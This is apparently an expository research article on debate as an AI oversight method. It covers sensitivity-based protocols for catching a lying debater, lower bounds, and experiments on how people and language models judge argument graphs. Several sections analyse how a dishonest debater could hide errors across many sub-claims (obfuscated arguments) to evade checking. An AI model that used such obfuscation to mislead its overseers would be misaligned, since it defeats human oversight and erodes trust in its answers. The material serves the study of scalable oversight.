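To cover any way of combining sub-claims, Li and colleagues define a sensitive block as a set of sub-claims whose truth values, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is then the solution to a linear program, which is the problem of maximising or minimising a sum under constraints that are also sums. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero, and

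maximise Σ w_B, where for each sub-claim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

This measures how many ways of overturning the conclusion can fit into the argument without leaning too heavily on any one sub-claim. A large value means that a liar has many different places to hide an error. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, and the task is to

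minimise Σ tᵢ, where for each sensitive block the weights of the sub-claims in it add up to at least 1.

Bob can use the dual weights to decide where to look. For the majority vote, the papers that Alice counts in support all get the same weight, and the others get none. If she claims that s of the 99 papers support the conclusion, it fails only if at least s − 49 of those claims are false. Each of those s papers therefore gets a weight of 1/(s − 49), and ρ = s/(s − 49).

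| Papers Alice counts in support | Fewest false claims that reverse the majority | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 52 | 3 | 17.3 | at least 6% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |

The value for 66 papers is slightly below 4 because papers come in whole numbers.

### Sampling a sub-claim

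The protocol sets a limit on ρ and a depth d, and then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers must imply what she has said about the current claim, or she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random with probability tᵢ/Σtⱼ, and it becomes the current claim.
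5. After d levels, a person judges the claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the person's.

If Alice can solve every sub-claim and has a decomposition within the limit, she always wins by telling the truth. If her original answer is wrong, her chance of losing is at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

The proof goes level by level. Suppose Alice is wrong about the current claim. Correcting all her false sub-answers together would reverse her conclusion, since correct sub-answers imply the correct conclusion. Her false sub-answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their dual weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound holds at each of the d levels, so he picks a false sub-answer at every level with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

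Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-answers, but not which of them are false. Solving the program could be slow if the dependence is complicated, because there may be exponentially many sensitive blocks, but a short formula is enough for a majority vote.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob catches a false answer at least once in 4⁵ = 1,024 runs on average, so about 4,700 runs would give him a 99% chance of catching it. In each run, Alice answers 99 sub-claims at each of the five levels, so 4,700 runs require about 2.3 million answers. That is a lot of work, but about 4,000 times less than checking all 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final claims in the full tree.

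If a person judged the end of every run, they would make 4,700 judgments. Bob can spare the judge most of these if he can predict the judge's answers. He carries out the runs himself and calls on the judge only when he reaches a final claim he expects the judge to reject. Li and colleagues do not describe this variation, but it follows from their proof, since an honest Alice's final claims always match the judge's answers.

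The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question separately. Each debater's honest strategy also works whatever the other does, so Bob's doesn't have to be designed around Alice's. But the two protocols reject the same true arguments. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, Alice will lose unless she can find a more robust argument for her answer.

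The RSA example shows that low sensitivity at each level is not enough when the tree is deep. Splitting a range into two halves gives ρ = 2, lower than for most of the majority votes in the table. But the split has to be repeated about 1,024 times, which makes ρᵈ about 2¹⁰²⁴, far too large to be feasible. Li and colleagues have in mind trees whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, which keeps ρᵈ polynomial.

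### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree if human judgment is a black box, where the only way to learn what the judge would say is to ask. They assume that each final claim in the tree is a different question and that every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the entire tree and may question Alice freely.

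A checker who is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries to human judgment. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and 99% reliability, the minimum is 1,004 queries, and the protocol uses about 4,700.

The proof starts from a tree in which Alice's answer is correct and records how often the checker queries each final claim. Since the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ, there are many different sets of final claims where changing the judgments would reverse the answer. For at least one of these sets, a checker that makes m queries has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of querying any claim in it. Changing the judgments in that set makes Alice's answer false, but the checker's queries will usually return the same results as before.

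Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, but it is consistent with the lower bound because Bob's predictions of the judge also count as queries, and he may have to make one for every step. The lower bound therefore applies to the total number of queries, and a protocol can only determine how they are divided between Bob and the judge.

### Argument trees

Li and colleagues do not discuss argument graphs. We derived the results in this subsection ourselves by applying their definition of sensitivity to argument trees.

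Suppose Alice applies the usual labelling rules to an argument with k attackers in a tree of attacks.

| Alice's label | What would reverse it | Sensitivity | Where Bob looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | any one attacker turning out to be accepted | k | an attacker chosen at random |
| Rejected | every attacker she calls accepted turning out to be rejected | 1 | any attacker she calls accepted |

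The second row has a sensitivity of 1 because the only sensitive block is the set of all the attackers she calls accepted. If she is wrong about the argument, she is wrong about every member of that set, so Bob can pick any of them.

Consider again the tree of 1,093 statements, in which every statement has three possible replies and the debate lasts for six rounds of reply. Alice says that the opening claim is accepted, and she is wrong. Bob has a chance of at least 1/3 of choosing an attacker that she has mislabelled. She says that this attacker is rejected, so at the next level he follows any reply that she calls accepted and cannot miss. The two kinds of level alternate, and his overall chance of reaching a final statement that she has mislabelled is at least

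1/3 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/27.

Li and colleagues state their theorem with the same ρ at every level, which would give only 1/3⁶ = 1/729, but their proof allows a different value at each level, which gives 1/27. A debater who can't see the flaw has at least a 1 in 27 chance of catching it per run, and needs 123 runs for a 99% chance. If the debate lasts for 20 rounds, the chance per run falls to 1 in 59,049 (3¹⁰), and a 99% chance takes about 270,000 runs.

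This is a large saving over checking all 3²⁰ final statements, but it doesn't come from random sampling. In the six-round tree, the 79-statement proof that the opening claim is accepted ends in only 27 final statements. If Alice wrote the proof out, checking those 27 would settle the claim with certainty, so 123 random runs are worse. Random sampling does help with the majority vote. Confirming a majority with certainty means checking 50 papers, but a single random check has about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim of two thirds.

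Argument trees gain so little because, under Dung's rules, one accepted attacker defeats an argument however much else supports it. Accepting an argument with 100 attackers therefore means being right about all 100. If Bob supplies the objections, he could also push a true claim over the limit on ρ by adding worthless ones. Li and colleagues' protocol prevents this by having Alice write the decomposition, but then somebody has to check that she doesn't leave out an objection she can't answer.

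### Do real questions have robust arguments?

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to verify in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work on stable protocols, are more hopeful. They expect ρ to be a small constant in empirical science and law, where a conclusion often rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also argue that a judge should distrust any argument that needs a long series of imprecise judgments to be exactly right, so on their view a protocol that rejects such arguments does what a sensible judge would do anyway.

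That is a good reason to distrust a fragile argument, but it doesn't show that a more stable one exists. Alice needs only one stable decomposition, and she can sometimes make one by adding evidence. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a system that has written software supplies overlapping tests, so that no single test has to be conclusive. Adding evidence can't protect a mathematical proof in this way, because one false line invalidates it. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, and use debate for the rest.

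Many practical questions mix the two kinds. A plan to repair a bridge may rest on several independent surveys of its condition and on a sequence of calculations in which every step has to be right. Even when each step is robust, the average number of runs needed to catch a lie once grows with depth. With ρ = 4, it is about a thousand for five levels, a million for ten, and a trillion for 20.

There is little evidence on either side. Barnes and Christiano's pessimism comes from a small number of physics questions, and the majority vote is an invented example. Neither paper on stable protocols measures ρ for real arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and lists stability among the assumptions the protocol needs.

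It is also unclear how often obfuscation would occur. One reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that it might be possible only in circumstances a judge could recognise, because a liar has to spread a small chance of error over many sub-claims without contradicting any of them. Another commenter thought weak forms would be common, but that Bob could usually expose them by using more computing time than Alice. Factoring is a hard case because Bob learns nothing until he finds a factor.

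### Must human judgment be a black box?

The lower bound holds only if the checker can do nothing with human judgment except ask for it. Stronger methods exist without that restriction. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover, with no opponent, can convince a randomised polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box. Fortnow traced this to the proof techniques, which exploit algebraic properties of the computation being checked. No such properties are known for human judgments such as a person's opinion of a scientific paper.

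Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, nevertheless designed protocols with a single prover for computations that consult a black box. According to Li and colleagues, these work under either of two conditions, one of which is that the computation gives the same result even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. This is a special case of low sensitivity. If a fraction ε of the answers must change to alter the result, ρ is at most 1/ε. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, 17 answers must change, so the bound is 99/17, or about 5.8. Bob can achieve 3.9 because he doesn't check the papers that Alice already counts against her conclusion. The protocols also need the whole computation laid out at the start, whereas Alice can build her decomposition during the debate.

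The other condition is that the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The lower bound does not apply to such a black box. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical methods could be adapted to human judgment, because this would require something like reading the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help, and whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

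Developers could replace the human judge with a model trained to predict that person's judgments, as Irving and colleagues suggested for saving human time. Methods that require access to the judge's code could then apply in principle, but they would prove only what the model would have output. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras expect such models to be flawed because they are trained on a limited number of human judgments.

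## How people and language models judge whole graphs and partial debates

The theorems about debate assume that the judge makes no mistakes, whether it labels a whole graph or checks one step. Researchers have tested people and language models on both tasks, but on far smaller cases than the theorems cover.

### Do people accept a defended argument?

*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) began with the simplest kind of defence, where B attacks A and C attacks B. All of Dung's rules accept A here. In one example, A is the argument that Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so her bill is large. B is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit it. C is that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. Reading C restored only some of people's confidence in A.

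A second experiment used two defenders that contradict each other. Argument A is that Cody can't escape by flying because he doesn't fly. B is that he does fly because he is a bird. The defenders are C, that he isn't a bird because he is a rabbit, and D, that he isn't a bird because he is a cat. The grounded rule accepts none of the four arguments, while every preferred extension contains A, because it also contains either C or D, and each of those defeats B. Confidence in A recovered about as much as it did with one defender, which Rahwan and colleagues count as evidence for the preferred rule.

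Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, questioned whether readers saw the graphs the experimenters intended. They showed the arguments to 27 students and 14 argumentation researchers. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the attacks as one-way, as intended, and most thought the arguments attacked each other. If A and B attack each other, and so do B and C, the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B}. Because A is in only one of them, a reader should stay partly unsure of it. The incomplete recovery of confidence in A may therefore have been a correct reading of a different graph.

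For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume wrote new arguments in which most readers saw the intended attacks. They gave 130 students sets of three to five arguments and asked them to accept, reject or stay undecided about each one. Students answered alone, discussed the set in a group, then gave a final answer. Sixty students saw the graph with two rival defenders. On the two arguments where the rules disagree, the preferred rule predicted all the answers about scientific publications and 97.5% of those about a calculation tool, but only 67.5% of those about news reports. One news argument claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Even in the simple graph, where every rule predicts acceptance, only 40% accepted it, presumably because they found it implausible.

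### Rings of three and rings of six

Another 25 students saw three arguments attacking one another in a ring, like the witnesses in the parcel dispute. Each of the three also attacked B, and B attacked A. The grounded and preferred rules accept nothing in this graph, because each argument in the ring attacks the only argument that could defend it. These rules predicted 12% of the answers about A and B. A rule called CF2, which rejects B and accepts A, predicted 56%.

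CF2 handles one cluster of arguments at a time, a group whose members can all reach each other by following attacks. Within a cluster, it chooses a conflict-free set that cannot grow, whether or not the set defends itself. It then removes whatever the chosen arguments attack in other clusters and repeats the process on what remains. In the ring, CF2 can choose any one of the three arguments, and each of them defeats B. A person who decides that one witness must be right, without knowing which, might reason the same way. In the parcel dispute, the CF2 extensions are {A, C}, {A, D}, {A, E} and {B, D}, so a judge could believe Clara, which none of Dung's rules allows.

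Large graphs would still be hard to evaluate if we followed people's intuitions about rings. Cramer and Guillaume do not discuss complexity, but it follows from the definition of CF2. A proposed CF2 extension is quick to check, and the standard translation from formulas still works, because each extension contains one literal from each pair and contains φ only if those literals defeat every clause argument. Credulous acceptance is therefore NP-complete. Skeptical acceptance is coNP-complete by the same argument with ¬φ added, which puts it one level of the polynomial hierarchy below skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule.

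*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes a later experiment with twelve graphs of three to eight arguments. Sixty-one students each judged six of the graphs. They had to find treasure on an imaginary island where some islanders called others untrustworthy. The invented setting kept outside knowledge from affecting the answers. The students saw a drawing of the attacks, so they only had to work out which arguments to accept.

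| Rule | Agreement with all 61 students | Agreement with the 27 who used a more demanding strategy |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 65.8% |

The grounded rule's score is less impressive than it looks because the rule leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who always ticked "undecided" would have agreed with it on 80% of them. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly consistent with each other, 22 never gave a consistent answer that differed from the grounded rule. The rule predicted answers poorly in the earlier experiment. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that the larger graphs and the unfamiliar setting led more students to choose "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. They have not tested this explanation, and the graph size and the setting changed at the same time.

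One graph contained a ring of six arguments and two further arguments, I and J. The preferred rule accepts alternate arguments in the ring, which can be done in two ways. Both defeat I, so the rule rejects I and accepts J. CF2 also allows a set of two opposite members of the ring, and leaves both I and J undecided. On this graph, the 27 students who used the more demanding strategy agreed more with the preferred rule than with CF2. Among all the students who judged it, "reject" and "undecided" tied as the most common answer for I.

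Some students made the more basic mistake of giving incoherent answers, which clashed with their own answers about the attackers. For example, they accepted both an argument and one that attacks it. More than one answer in eight was incoherent, even after group discussion and with the graph in view. Twelve students gave incoherent answers at least a fifth of the time. The experiment was designed to compare rules, so it does not show how quickly people's accuracy falls as a graph grows.

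Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, also found that people's evaluations of arguments written in plain English matched the arguments' formal status in most cases.

### Language models that have to find the graph

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, gave four language models the text of a debate as a numbered list of arguments and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. The models did not see which arguments attacked or supported which. The correct ranking came from applying a method called QuAD to the full graph. QuAD gives each argument a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Attackers lower the number and supporters raise it, and stronger ones have more effect.

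The debates came from the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* and from 19 topics on Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments. The table shows the average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last column shows results for prompts with three worked examples that explain the relations step by step.

| Debate | Arguments | Plain prompt | Three worked examples |
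|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Debatepedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |

When given worked examples, the models did better on the shorter debates than on the longer ones. But three acts of one play are a small sample, and the acts differ in content as well as length. With the plain prompt, the models did about as badly on the short Debatepedia topics as on the longest act.

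The order of the arguments also affected the results. Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing the graph and retested one model, Llama 3 70B. With worked examples, its correlation with the algorithm's ranking fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The algorithm's ranking doesn't depend on the order, so the model must have been relying partly on the flow of the conversation.

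The length of the arguments also mattered. On Debatepedia, the plain prompt gave a correlation of 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. Worked examples removed this difference but not the effect of position. Even with them, the correlation was 0.41 for the earliest quarter of a debate and 0.72 for the next.

Computational complexity cannot explain these errors. None of the graphs has a cycle, and on average each has one fewer relation than it has arguments, as a tree does, so a program could score every argument in a single pass. The models had to find the relations first, and they often got them wrong. Sanayei and colleagues scored the models' lists of relations using F1, which is lower when relations are missed or invented and is 1 for a perfect list. Given three worked examples, the models averaged 0.71 on Debatepedia and 0.56 on the play.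 Running QuAD on each model's own list would show how much of the error came from misreading the debate and how much from ranking the arguments badly.

The reference ranking gives every argument the same starting strength, so a model would lose marks if it ranked an argument highly because facts outside the debate supported it well. All four models date from 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

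### Language models that receive the graph

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, gave models a list of abstract arguments and attacks, so the models did not have to extract these from prose. The models had to write out the labelling themselves. A conventional program supplied the correct answers and, for training, a step-by-step account of how to reach them.

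Two small models trained on 60,000 random graphs of 6 to 25 arguments were tested on 2,000 other graphs. An answer about the grounded extension counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right arguments. The table shows the results for one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, and for the larger GPT-4o without this training.

| Rule | GPT-4o, untrained | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
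|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 54% | 31% | 97% |
| Complete | 48% | 43% | 91% |
| Preferred | 49% | 37% | 88% |
| Stable | 58% | 53% | 90% |

The untrained models often failed at the grounded rule, which is the easiest to compute. The figures for the other rules are not directly comparable, because the prompts for those tasks already included the correct grounded labelling. Accuracy fell when a model had to build on a grounded labelling it had computed itself.

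The models' typical mistakes were inventing an attack, forgetting a label assigned a few lines earlier, or stopping before the procedure had finished. When computing complete extensions, they also missed some or accepted two arguments that attacked each other. A judge who wrote out the labelling by hand could make the same mistakes.

The trained models were less accurate on graphs larger than any they had trained on. With 26 to 35 arguments, Qwen2.5-7B found the grounded extension 85% of the time if its training had included the reasons for each step, and 68% if it had not. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that accuracy falls with graph size, since the models received every attack and the task did not depend on what the arguments meant. It does not show how accurate they would be on hard graphs, because the random graphs had only 1.4 preferred extensions on average, whereas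 a graph built from a formula can have exponentially many.

A program can compute the grounded extension of such graphs without error in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use a language model for it. The results matter mainly for a model that judges a debate directly, because it may have to do some of this labelling without writing it down.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

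Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compared a formula and a language model on the same graphs, using 2,186 questions from six datasets. The questions were about who had won a real debate or dispute, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case or which side gained more audience support.

For each question, a language model played the speakers in turn and wrote arguments for and against the proposed answer. In a second round, it wrote arguments that supported or attacked the first set. It also rated the strength of each argument and of each relation between arguments. Ten speakers produce a tree of 31 arguments, counting the proposed answer. A separate model, built to give probabilities for fixed answers, supplied a starting estimate for the proposed answer.

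A formula then worked from the last arguments back to the proposed answer. If every relation has full weight, an argument with starting strength b and attackers of strengths v₁, v₂ and so on ends with strength

b × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

A similar rule raises the strength of an argument that has supporters. Suppose C attacks B, B attacks A, and all three start at 0.5. C lowers B to 0.25, so B lowers A only to 0.375. Without C, B would lower A to 0.25. C therefore restores half of the strength that A would otherwise lose. This resembles the partial recovery that Rahwan and colleagues observed, though misread attacks could also explain their result.

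| Method | Who made the final judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and starting estimate | formula | 78.4% |
| Starting estimate alone | probability model | 77.0% |
| Graph and starting estimate | language model | 75.1% |
| Graph with a neutral starting estimate | formula | 74.8% |
| Original debate only | language model | 74.4% |
| Text of the generated arguments | language model | 73.9% |

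The formula was right on about 73 more questions than the language model given the same graph, ratings and starting estimate. The language model did worse than the starting estimate alone. This suggests that combining the arguments is itself a source of error, at least for this model.

The graph contributed little to the formula's success. With a neutral starting estimate, the formula did barely better than a language model that simply read the debate. The second round roughly tripled the number of arguments in the graph, but the formula's accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 78.4%, and the accuracy of the language model that read the text of the generated arguments fell from 75.1% to 73.9%. Answers were scored against who won the debate, and the side with the better case may have lost, so a high score would not show that a method can find the truth.

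Han and colleagues used Dung's grounded rule to check factual claims against passages found on the web. A language model picked out pairs of passages that contradicted each other, and another model scored how credible each passage was. In each pair, the more credible passage attacked the less credible one, so the attacks could not form a cycle. A program computed the grounded extension and passed the result to a language model, which gave the verdict.

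When each claim had ten passages, the program accepted all ten in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so its output usually gave the language model no reason to prefer one passage to another. On the dataset with the most conflict, the language model's accuracy was 78.2% with the passages alone, 76.7% when it also saw which passages the program had accepted, and 80.3% when it saw the credibility scores as well. Most of the judging happened before the program ran, because the credibility scores determined every attack.

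### A judge who sees six pixels

The hidden-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues is an early test of a judge that sees only part of the material. They first trained a neural network judge on random pixels, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When the liar had to commit to a false digit, the honest side won 88.9% of the debates with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

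Part of this gain came from giving the judge an easier question. The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between only two in the debate with committed answers. When the liar could change its answer, the judge again chose among all ten, and letting the opposing debaters choose the six pixels raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4%.

The debaters did much more work than the judge. Before each move, the program playing them ran 10,000 simulated continuations and checked how the judge would respond to each one. A six-pixel game therefore took about 60,000 such checks, while the judge gave one verdict on six pixels. To search this way in a debate with a human judge, the debaters would need a model of that person.

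When a lie succeeded, the dishonest debater had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not show that part of an 8 was missing. The honest side also won slightly more often when it had the last move, taking 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue to a human judge over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully when both players knew the game, but they reported no win rates.

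### What each experiment left to the judge

Judging a debate can involve reading many arguments, deciding which attacks are sound, and working out what to accept. The table shows how each experiment divided this work.

| Experiment | Largest case | Who identified the attacks | Who worked out the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure island | 8 arguments | experimenters | students |
| Ranking debate arguments | 39 arguments | language model | the same language model |
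| Labelling abstract graphs | 35 arguments | supplied with the graph | language model |
| Predicting who won | 3 arguments per speaker, plus the proposed answer | language model | formula or language model |
| Checking facts on the web | 10 passages | language model and credibility scores | program, then language model |
| Hidden digit | 6 pixels | no attacks | neural network |

The treasure island and abstract graph tasks come closest to isolating the computation of acceptance. People and untrained models both made many mistakes on graphs that a solver would handle easily, so their calculations become unreliable long before worst-case complexity matters. The ranking experiment combined all three kinds of work, so its errors are hard to trace to any one of them. Cramer and Guillaume's pilot studies measured how people identify attacks, but only for pairs of arguments.

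None of these experiments gave judges the same questions both as a full argument graph and as a single path through it. The digit game compared chosen pixels with random ones, and the people who judged whole graphs never saw shorter versions of them.

A direct comparison could use debate trees in which every statement has three possible replies. Trees with one, two, three and four rounds of reply would have 4, 13, 40 and 121 statements, while a single path would have only two to five. One group of judges could decide from the whole tree. A second could rule on the soundness of every statement and leave the labelling to a program, and a third could see only the path that two debaters chose. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would show how much people lose by doing the labelling themselves, and the difference between the second and third would show how much they lose by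 seeing only one path. Timing each group would show how much time the single path saves. Some of the questions would have to involve obfuscated arguments, because a test in which the debaters could always find the flaw would favour the single path.
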